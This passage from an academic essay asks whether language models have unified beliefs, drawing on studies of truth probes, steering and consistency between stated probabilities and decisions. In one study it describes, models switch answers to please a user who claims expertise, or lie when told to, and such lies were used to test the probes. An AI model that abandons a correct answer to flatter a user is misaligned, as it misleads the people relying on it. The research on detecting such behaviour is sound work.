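Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model trained only to predict text generally has no beliefs, because its internal states do their job if they help it predict, even when they represent the world falsely. Such a model also doesn't need to be consistent, since the text it learns from is full of contradictions. But if later training rewards truthful answers, the model's states can come to aim at truth and become beliefs. They must then also be coherent, because the truth is consistent. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge,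 however, that human raters reward what they think is true, which may be false.

This account gives a reason to take the third premise of the argument from unity seriously. When raters judge a model's answers, they directly reward whatever produces those answers, but the states behind its choices might never receive the same training. On this standard, the model could answer from a belief but choose on the basis of something that is not a belief.

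Hofweber and colleagues base their argument about credences on accuracy. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between credences and truth values, counting truth as 1 and falsity as 0. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 that Lake Baikal holds more water and credence 0.6 that it doesn't. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the score would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, which is better whichever claim is true. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and is more accurate in every case.

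Now suppose that one person has the first credence and another has the second, and that each is otherwise coherent. Their combined score would still improve if both moved to 0.5, but neither has a reason to move. The first person would be more accurate at 0.5 if the claim is false and less accurate if it is true. The argument therefore shows a fault only if both credences belong to one body of belief.

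Hofweber and colleagues suggest testing a model's coherence by asking it questions and checking whether the answers are consistent. This test can reveal irrationality only if the answers express one set of beliefs. Even then, they warn, it would be hard to tell whether a contradiction is a failure of rationality or the result of learning accurately from contradictory text.

### The sceptics

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that as models get better at mimicking human language, people become more likely to see them as more human than they are. Words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" make this worse. The danger is greatest when these words lead us to expect certain behavior. Long experience with people leads us to expect that a colleague who says a bridge is safe will be willing to cross it, will change her mind if an engineer finds a crack, and will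 say the same tomorrow.

A language model learns from text by millions of authors who disagree with each other. To predict that text well, it has to continue a believer's sentences in one place and a disbeliever's in another. The task does not require the state that produces "the bridge is safe" to guide a decision about crossing the bridge. A sceptic can accept that the model has detailed representations of bridges and still say that "believes" implies a connection between assertion, evidence and action that nobody has established. This objection is harder to answer than the complaint that models only predict words, because it holds even if prediction can produce representations.

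*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that meaningful language requires, though people can still gain knowledge from the outputs. If that is right, a model that answers "True" is not asserting anything, and it lacks the part of the role of belief that involves assertion.

On the other side, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that the ordinary practice of attributing mental states gives us some reason to attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models, provided we understand these in undemanding terms. It recommends more caution about consciousness. Further evidence can override the reason for attributing beliefs, including evidence that a model does not behave as the attributed belief would lead us to expect. Researchers could test this by giving a model a credible new survey of Lake Baikal's volume within a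 conversation. If its answers, inferences and bets all change accordingly, attributing a belief to the model has helped predict its behaviour. If only its answers change, the sceptic has an example of the separation that the argument from unity describes.

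## What a probe for belief assumes and what probes find

Giving a model a credible new survey of Lake Baikal would test its belief from the outside, through what it writes. A probe is more direct because it reads the model's activations. If probes for belief work, researchers can use them to find out what a model takes to be true even when they have reason to distrust its answers. But researchers have to decide what the probe should detect, and in doing so they can assume that the model has one belief state.

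### How researchers train and read a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical recipe:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each one 1 or 0.
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer for the last token. A token's activations can draw only on the text up to that point, so only the last token can reflect the whole statement.
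3. Subtract the average activations from each record, so that every statement becomes a point *h* measured from the centre of the data.
4. Find a list of weights *w*, one for each activation, that brings *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*h*)) close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here *w*·*h* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results.
5. Test the probe on statements that it did not see in training.

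The weights define the truth direction, and a statement gets a higher *p* the further it lies along this direction. Suppose there were only two activations, with weights 2 and −1. A statement with activations 1 and 0.5 would have *w*·*h* = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the probe would output 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. We would read this as "true". The main model that Poulis and colleagues study has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, but the calculation is the same.

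Researchers often report a probe's success as an AUROC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and a probe that scores statements at random has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means the probe separates the statements perfectly but gives the false ones the higher scores.

With thousands of activations available, a probe might find a pattern unrelated to what the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* by training four kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about animals. All four had an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers, the same probes scored near chance, between 0.50 and 0.58, so the pattern they had found came from the model's training.

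A probe's output of 0.82 is not necessarily the model's credence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and based entirely on the uncle's opinions, but he doesn't share them, and he buys shares according to his own view. Similarly, training adjusts the probe to make its outputs accurate, whether or not they match the model's credences.

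### Learning truth from labels

Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* describes an early probe trained on labelled statements. They wrote 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, and used a small neural network as the probe to classify the activations of the model OPT-6.7b. Each time, they trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, since a probe that had only learned something about cities should fail on animals, and they found that it did well across topics.

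Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, a larger model from Meta, and kept the best of ten probes for each test. Accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 97% on an extra set of statements about capital cities, which overlapped with the training data. They then negated statements by adding "not". For example, "The earth orbits the sun", which is true, became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is false. The table gives the probes' accuracy at three of the model's last layers. About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score about 50%.

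| Statements tested | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Negated facts, with no negations in training | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Negated facts, after training on the plain facts and on negated statements about companies | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Negated companies, with no negations in training | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
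| Negated companies, after training on the plain statements and on negated facts | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

A probe that ignored "not" would classify each negated fact the same way as the original, so it would be right about the negations only when it was wrong about the originals, which is about 18% of the time. The probes' actual accuracy on the negations was 37% to 41%, which suggests that they responded mostly to the claim being negated, but also to something else. More varied training helped, but accuracy stayed far below that for plain statements.

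Levinstein and Herrmann accept that more negated sentences in training would probably produce a better probe. Their deeper worry is that a probe learns to predict labels, and people can only label statements whose truth is settled. Among settled statements, the true ones are also the ones that scientists accept, most people believe and anyone can check online. To separate truth from these other properties, we would need many statements that we know are true but hardly anyone believes. So a probe could pass every test we can give it and still measure popularity, and we would find out only on the disputed questions we wanted the probe for.

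### Learning truth from consistency

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". Nobody tells the probe which is true. If it outputs *p*⁺ for the statement and *p*⁻ for the negation, training tries to minimise the loss

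*L* = (1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²,

averaged over all the pairs. The first term penalises the probe if the two outputs do not add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term penalises it for sitting on the fence, since a probe could make the first term zero by answering 0.5 to everything.

Suppose that *p*⁺ = 0.9 and *p*⁻ = 0.2. The first term is (1 − 0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.01 and the second is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. If the outputs were 0.2 for the statement and 0.9 for the negation, the probe would favor the negation instead, but the loss would still be 0.05 because it doesn't depend on whether the statement is true.

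The loss also does not measure confidence. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme answers even if the model is unsure, so researchers could at most recover plain belief.

If exactly one member of every pair has some property, a probe that outputs 1 for that member and 0 for the other has a loss of (1 − 1 − 0)² + 0² = 0, the lowest possible. Truth is such a property, but so is being a sentence without "not", and so is being what a particular flat-earther would say, as long as she has an opinion about every pair. Levinstein and Herrmann add that we can build more of these properties at will. For any property *P*, the probability that a statement is true and has *P* and the probability that it is false or lacks *P* add up to 1. Checking that outputs obey the laws of probability therefore rules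 out some candidate properties without singling out truth.

Burns and colleagues knew that a probe might just detect the negation. To hide the negation, they adjusted the activations of the affirmative and negated statements separately, so that both groups had the same average and spread. Their probes were often more than 80% accurate, and tended to be slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. Average accuracy was highest for UnifiedQA, at 84.8%, and was 62.1% for GPT-J, the only model they tested with the design that chatbots use.

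Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, whereas Burns and colleagues had mostly used longer pairs, such as film reviews introduced as positive or negative. The probes easily achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. It cannot fall below 50%, because the loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". At the fourth layer from the end, the loss was 0.003 and the average output was 0.99 for affirmative statements and 0.01 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect "not" despite the adjustment. At the eighth layer from the end, the probe tracked something else unrelated to truth.

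### Whether the fault lies in the probe or the model

Bao and colleagues dispute the diagnosis of the failures with labelled data. They suggest that the model itself was inconsistent, and that a simple probe will find a consistent truth direction if the model has one. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. Success only required an AUROC above 0.5, which is a weak standard, but the probes clearly succeeded on more topics in the more capable models, where the choice of probe also made little difference.

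A probe's accuracy can also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about the locations of cities, at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were almost perfect on such statements from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10 they had an AUROC of about 0 on negated statements, which means they almost always scored false ones above true ones. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction along which "not" swaps the positions of true and false statements explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, while a direction that tracks truth with or without "not" explained about 10%. In later layers, the second direction explained more than the first. Perhaps the early layers represent the association between a city and a country, such as Paris and France, and only later layers incorporate the "not".

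This cannot easily explain the results for LLaMA 30b, since Levinstein and Herrmann probed its last layers, where the reversal should have been over. LLaMA 30b is older than the models Bao and colleagues tested, so its weakness is the more likely explanation. Either way, failures with negation are weak evidence about whether belief is one attitude or one store. Needing several layers to process "not" does not make a model divided, just as needing to hear the end of a sentence before judging it does not make a person divided.

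### Four standards for a belief-like representation

In a later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), propose four criteria for what a probe should look for. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. The supposed beliefs would help explain why the model does its tasks well only if they were mostly true.

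*Coherence* requires that the beliefs a probe finds be consistent with one another. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, the probe should also find a belief that the dog is to the left of the cup. The probe should also work on compound sentences. If it works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author", it should work on the two joined by "and".

*Uniformity* requires that the same representation, read in the same way, work for every subject. A model that marked truth along one line but reversed the direction for some subjects would not meet this requirement, because a researcher would need to know the subject before interpreting the probe's output.

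*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation in a way appropriate to belief. Suppose someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and it chooses the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it relied on the representation. The uncle example doesn't meet this requirement, because the uncle made no use of the reversed forecasts.

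### Where the standards assume a single state

The assumption of a single belief state comes from the uniformity criterion, which Herrmann and Levinstein say makes sense if we are looking for a "single, unified belief-representation". Accuracy and coherence do not require a single state, since a model could have ten separate representations of truth that are all accurate and all agree. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation for a probe to read.

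They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant to let researchers check a probe on settled questions and then apply it to open ones. Whether a model meets the requirement also depends on the tools available. If a researcher had a good theory of where to look for each belief, they could read different sentences at different layers, and the model would count as highly uniform. It would be odd if a model came to have beliefs because researchers got better tools. So uniformity is better understood as a condition for measuring beliefs conveniently than as a condition for having them.

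Beliefs in different formats can combine in reasoning as long as the rest of the system can use both formats. A defender could reply that a shared format makes this easier, but a bilingual person can learn one premise in English and another in French and still draw the conclusion.

The requirement that a model use the representation is harder to dismiss as a convenience. On a representationalist theory, a state that never affects what the model does is not a belief, however accurately a probe can read it. The argument from unity also requires one state to do everything a belief does, and tests of use rarely check for this. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark altered a model's supposed truth representations and measured how this changed its probability of answering "True" or "False". But one representation could control those answers while another controlled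 the model's bets. A test of unity would need to alter one state and check whether the model's answers, inferences and choices all changed.

Interpretationists and superficialists would not require use in this sense, and Herrmann and Levinstein agree that many accounts of belief do not need internal representations. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models because they think that models' behaviour offers too little evidence. A model cannot receive its winnings from a bet, and it is unclear whether it would want them. This reason for looking inside is weaker for systems that carry out long tasks with many decisions, because they provide more behaviour to interpret.

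### General and specific truth directions

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four criteria. They trained linear probes on the activations passed from layer to layer and on the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering, or pushing the activations along a probe's direction, reliably changed the models' later behavior, so the models met the criterion of use. Training the probes on varied data gave truth directions consistent across domains. Coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for individual heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing propositional attitudes to models on some standard theories, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

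The moderate coherence result matters most for the one-value assumption. If a probe's readings for related sentences do not fit together, the model may have no settled value for the claim, or the probe may also be picking up something about the wording, and a coherence score cannot distinguish between these explanations. The uniformity result is also ambiguous. It shows that one probe can work for many subjects, but the model might not rely on the direction the probe found.

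Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, pursue this second point. Some earlier studies had found truth directions that worked across subjects, while others had found that probes failed outside their training domain. Ying and colleagues propose that both are right, because models contain general directions, specific ones, and others in between. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used statements of five kinds, with an example of each here:

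- definitional: a triangle has three sides;
- empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level;
- logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C;
- fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor;
- ethical: "I told the jury the correct information."

Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They failed on two sets of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one set, the model answered a science question, then switched to a different answer preferred by a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against what the user expected and counted as a lie. But a single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so a general direction existed even though training on one domain had failed to find it.

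The labels in the set with the expert user assume that the model keeps the same belief in both conversations. Ying and colleagues treat the first answer as the model's true belief and the second as a lie. But a mathematician's opinion is evidence about a mathematical question, and the model might have changed its belief in response. In that case, a factual probe that finds no lie is correct.

To separate the general directions from the specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, deleted its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. The first direction was 85% to 100% accurate, depending on the domain, and later ones also worked across domains. After removing several shared directions, they trained probes on single domains and found directions that were accurate there and close to chance elsewhere. In a separate experiment, they erased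 everything that a linear probe could use to classify one kind of statement. New probes for the other kinds were still perfect on their own domains, though some no longer worked on certain other domains. So the activations encode information about truth many times, in partly overlapping forms.

They also found a measure that predicts how well a probe trained on one domain will work on another. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the probes for the two domains, the measure is

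(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂) / √((*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁)(*w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂)),

where Σ records how the activations vary together across the test statements. Suppose there are two activations, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1, and that they vary independently. Let the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine of the angle between them is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. The new measure gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because the activation on which they disagree hardly varies. Across pairs of domains, this measure accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC (*R*² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%.

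This is useful to anyone building probes, and it shows that earlier studies could have exaggerated the differences between truth directions by measuring ordinary angles. But it is weaker evidence about belief than it seems. The measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements, before conversion to probabilities. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly always right there, so another probe that gives almost the same scores must be nearly as accurate.

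In the steering experiment, Ying and colleagues asked Llama-8B 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along domain-specific directions raised the logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the ratio by about 1.05. Steering along the general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07, which multiplies the ratio by about 0.93. These small effects changed the model's confidence without reliably changing its answers. The factual questions also favour directions from factual domains, and the direction specific to lies told to please a user did even worse than the general one. Still, if the result holds up, the direction that best meets the uniformity criterion does not meet the use criterion. The general direction might be a mixture of specific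 ones that a probe can read but the model does not use as a unit. Researchers could use it to monitor a model, but they would be wrong to call it the model's belief state.

### Evidence about one store

The one-store assumption concerns whether information is available for every purpose, and information in several formats can all be available. Separate truth directions therefore don't show that a model's beliefs are fragmented, though they are easily mistaken for fragments, as the results of Poulis and colleagues illustrate. Their probes trained on single facts about cities handled negations and statements joined by "and", but failed on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The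 activations therefore carried information about whether the count was right, but not along the direction for shorter lists. Probes trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three.

We cannot infer that the model was unable to use its knowledge of Munich's location when counting. Poulis and colleagues did not study the model's answers, and longer lists differ from short ones in other ways, such as sentence length. To test whether the model uses one store both to locate Munich and to count German cities, researchers could alter the state that represents Munich as being in Germany and then ask the model to count. If it now counts one German city in the list instead of two, it uses the same state for both tasks. If it names a different country for Munich but still counts two, different information guides its count.

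The prompt affects the truth direction even when the subject stays the same. Poulis and colleagues presented some statements alone and others after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the two directions were almost at right angles in some layers. Probes from one setting sometimes failed in the other, but asking the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. People, too, can read something without judging it. Someone skimming a timetable may not consider whether it is right until a friend asks. The question may similarly lead the model to reach a verdict it hadn't reached before, in which case the two probes do not reveal conflicting beliefs. If the model had reached a verdict both times, it might have stored it differently.

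### Evidence about one attitude

A truth probe is supposed to detect belief, but its training data rarely separate belief from other attitudes. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes for empirical truth also classified "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. A reader of Tolkien believes only that this happens in the story. If the model represents the sentence as a claim about the story, the probe may be detecting an ordinary belief about a book. If it doesn't, the probe responds in the same way to what the model takes to be true and to what it accepts within a fiction. The probes' success on both kinds of sentence shows that the model represents them alike in some respect, which could be a shared attitude or just the fact that both match something in its training data.

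*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a study of how models keep track of stories, suggests where a difference in attitude might be found. The researchers gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models could complete both "Anna thinks the cup is" and "In fact the cup is" correctly. To find out how, the researchers copied small parts of the models' activations on one text into their activations on another and checked whether the answer changed.

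They found that the colour Anna believes the cup to be and its actual colour occupy the same kind of place in the activations, which they call a *value slot*. A part of the activations that controlled the answer about Anna's belief also controlled the answer about reality, at 87% to 95% of full strength in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. The slot served equally for beliefs stated in the text and beliefs the model had to work out from what a character could see.

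The model separates the two with a *router*, which acts at the end of the question and selects whether to report the believed colour or the real one. When Steele and colleagues copied the belief router from a text about another object, the model switched every time from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the colour from the other text. A separate router did the same for reality, and each had at most 16% of its usual effect when they used it in place of the other. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router reduced those about the cup from 100% to 2%.

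The model attributes these beliefs to a character; they are not its own. The reality in question is also only that of a two-sentence story, so the experiment does not show how the model represents what it takes to be true of the world. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. But a model's own attitudes could have the same arrangement. A model might store a proposition in the same way whether it believes it or merely supposes it, and distinguish the two only when it uses the proposition. A probe that reads the stored proposition could then give the same output in both cases.

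In one of their checks, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the colour word could tell perfectly whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. Yet the slot that controlled the answer at that word did not distinguish the two, and the router that did was somewhere else. So even a probe that separated a model's beliefs from its suppositions without error might be detecting a difference that the model does not use at that point.

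## Whether a model's answers and decisions come from one degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder test the one-value assumption without looking inside the model. They ask a language model many different questions about the same case and check whether a single number, *z*, can account for all its replies. They interpret *z*, which lies between 0 and 1, as the model's degree of belief in some claim about the case. Since they can't observe *z* directly, they infer it from some of the replies and use it to predict the rest.

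### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases come from three domains, with 500 cases in each. In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile, and the claim is that the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf domain, it reads part of a game in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the claim is that a certain player is a werewolf. In the social science domain, it reads the materials of a survey experiment, and the claim is that the average response was higher in Condition A than in Condition B.

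For each case, the model receives 16 prompts, all containing the same description. In three of them, it must give the probability of the claim, once as a number, once as one of five ranges, and once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it must make a decision. One is a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 also specify the stakes, in one of three framings. Four give a threshold, for instance to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least one third. Four offer a bet, and four specify how much worse it is to miss a case than to act needlessly.

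The 2:1 bet has a threshold of one third, as in the Lake Baikal case, and so does screening if a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test. A risk-neutral agent should therefore make the same decision under all three framings.

### Why the links from *z* have to be restricted

An unrestricted *z* could fit any behaviour, as could an access table with a separate row for every question. If each of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns of decisions had its own value of *z*, a single number would reproduce even the decisions of a model that chose at random. That number would encode the behaviour and have nothing to do with belief. Wilder writes on his blog that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs, and that any behaviour looks rational if we are allowed to attribute bizarre enough beliefs and preferences.

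Smolin and Wilder therefore limit how *z* can affect each output. The probability that the model writes must equal *z* on average, and the chance of a "yes" decision must rise with *z* along a simple curve. Once *z* is fixed, the outputs must also be independent of each other, so *z* must contain everything they have in common. Suppose a model gave diabetic patients ordinary probabilities of kidney disease but bet unusually often that they had it. Its bets would then share something that its probabilities lacked, and one *z* would fit both badly.

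For decisions with a threshold *t*, stated or implied, one version of the curve is

logit Pr(act) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*t*)],

where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of the odds *p*/(1 − *p*). The number *α* measures a general readiness to act, and *β* measures how sharply the decision depends on *z*. With *α* = 0 and *β* = 2, the odds of acting are the square of the odds for *z* divided by the odds for *t*.

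Let *t* be one third, which has odds of 0.5. If *z* = 0.6, with odds of 1.5, the ratio is 3 and the odds of acting are 3² = 9, so the model acts with probability 9/10 = 0.9. If *z* = 0.2, with odds of 0.25, the ratio is 0.5 and the odds of acting are 0.5² = 0.25, so the probability is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The larger *β* is, the closer the model comes to acting exactly when *z* exceeds *t*.

With these settings, a model whose *z* for the Lake Baikal claim is 0.6 would decline the 2:1 bet one time in ten, so one refusal is weak evidence against a single degree of belief. Three refusals in three separate conversations would have probability 0.001, so we would need another explanation. The model might have a *z* lower than the 60% it wrote, or it might be reluctant to bet, which would give bets a negative *α*. Other questions about the same claim can help separate these explanations, since a reluctance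 to bet should not affect a decision framed as a threshold.

### What one number predicts

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves separately for each of nine language models in each domain, and set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success by concordance, which extends the AUROC to outputs with more than two possible values. As with the AUROC, guessing gives 0.5. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variance in the outputs (*R*²). Weaker models scored much lower.

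The predictions also held up in new settings. Smolin and Wilder fitted one *α* and one *β* to two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and predicted decisions in the third. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and *R*² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A code tailored to one set of questions would be unlikely to carry over from questions about Werewolf to questions about kidney disease. Predictions for weaker models lost more accuracy when the setting changed.

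For the best models, the model's written probability alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs together, where performance is how far concordance exceeds chance (0.5). For example, if all the other outputs gave a concordance of 0.90 and the written probability gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%. Asking a capable model for a probability therefore measures *z* fairly well.

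If a model had one estimate behind its answers and a separate one behind its decisions, two numbers should predict its outputs better than one. Smolin and Wilder replaced *z* with a pair of numbers and refitted everything. Predictions barely changed in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. This is evidence against two estimates that often disagree, but it does not rule out two that nearly always rise and fall together, because a second number would then add little to the predictions.

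A model's responses can fit a single degree of belief, *z*, and still be inconsistent across equivalent questions. Smolin and Wilder calculated the *z* at which each model was equally likely to act or not. In the strongest models, it was close to the threshold in the prompt. Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision in another framing. One of them might have a *z* of 0.6 for Lake Baikal, write "60%" and refuse a 2:1 bet because it accepts such bets only above 0.7. Its answer and its refusal would then come from the same degree of belief, and the error would be in how it decides whether to bet.

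### Whether *z* belongs to the model or to the evidence

Suppose 16 doctors who have never met each receive the same patient's chart and one of the 16 questions. If they are good doctors, their replies will agree closely, and a single number for each patient will predict most of the replies. But the doctors do not share a belief state, because each has worked out a separate estimate from the chart.

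A language model could be like the 16 doctors. Every prompt about a patient contains the whole profile, so *z* might only summarise how strongly the profile suggests kidney disease. The trend with capability also fits this explanation, because as a model improves, its estimates should all get closer to the one the evidence supports, and so closer to each other. The agreement would then show that the model is competent on each question, but not that its answers draw on a common state.

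Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether a model's own answers predict its decisions better than another model's answers do. If GPT-5.6 Terra's probabilities predicted DeepSeek V3.2's bets as well as DeepSeek's own probabilities did, *z* would mostly describe the patient. Mistakes that recur across one model's outputs would be more revealing. If a model overrated the danger of a salty diet in its probabilities, bets and screening decisions, those outputs would share something that the evidence did not supply. Even that could come from the model repeating the same reasoning each time, so researchers would still have to alter an internal state and see whether the outputs change together.

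An interpretationist may accept this, since a doctor's belief about a patient also summarises the chart. But she has then shown only that one value describes the pattern in the model's outputs. Safety researchers often need the causal claim that changing one state would change both what the model says and what it does.

Models can be less consistent when the prompt contains no evidence for them to summarise. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a guessing game in which a language model secretly picks a target and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The models struggled to keep the same target from turn to turn. Picking a target is not much like forming a belief about the world, and a patient's profile would not drift in this way. Still, the result shows that consistent answers about a described case do not imply that a model can keep a value constant when the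 text does not specify it.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that a model's reported confidence depends more on whether the model commits to an answer or abstains than on whether the answer is right. A stated probability could therefore predict a decision because the decision influenced the probability, rather than the reverse. This is less of a worry for Smolin and Wilder's results, because each prompt asks for either a probability or a decision, so the model cannot adjust its number to a choice it has just made.

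### How much depends on the reasoning

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the model writes out its reasoning before each answer. Since the output is partly random, two runs on the same patient may contain different reasoning and reach different conclusions. To measure this variation, they took 30 cases in each domain and had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, each write five separate pieces of reasoning about every case, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece five times with a request for a probability, which produced 30 × 5 × 5 = 750 answers per model in each domain.

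About half of the variance in the answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Suppose the average answer varies between pieces of reasoning with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and individual answers vary around each average with the same standard deviation. The two variances are equal, so differences in reasoning explain half of the total variance. One instance's answers might then average near 35% and another's near 55%, although both instances had read the same profile.

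Smolin and Wilder then tried predicting decisions from probabilities, and probabilities from decisions, when the two followed the same reasoning and when they followed different reasoning about the same patient. When the reasoning differed, predictions were still better than chance, which suggests that instances of one model tend to agree. Predictions were generally better when the reasoning was the same, sometimes by a lot. Since the patient's profile was the same in both conditions, this improvement comes from a conclusion that one instance has reached and another has not.

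This result answers part of the objection about the doctors, because it shows that the outputs depend on something other than the original evidence. But that something may be the written reasoning. Each output can draw on it, so a shared text could keep the probabilities and decisions consistent without a shared internal state. The result also changes what *z* means in the main experiment, where each of the 16 outputs followed its own reasoning. There, *z* is closer to the centre of a cluster of estimates than to a number that every instance shares.

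### When decisions reveal more than the stated probability

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found mismatches between the probabilities that even strong models state and the decisions they make. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks: heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions. The model stated the probability of the condition in one conversation, and diagnosed it, ruled it out or deferred in another. Wilder also co-authored this paper.

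If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, the decision should contain no further information about the patient. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients and diagnoses heart disease in 40 of them. If 18 of those 40 have the disease (45%) but only 12 of the other 60 do (20%), the decisions contain information about who is sick that the stated probability does not. Yamin and colleagues proved that no agent in a very broad class of roughly rational agents could produce this pattern if the stated probability were its belief. The proof does not require knowing what the agent wants.

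All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To see how much information the stated probabilities left out, the researchers predicted the true diagnoses from the probabilities alone and then from the probabilities and decisions together. Adding the decisions reduced the error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek R1, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama-4 Scout.

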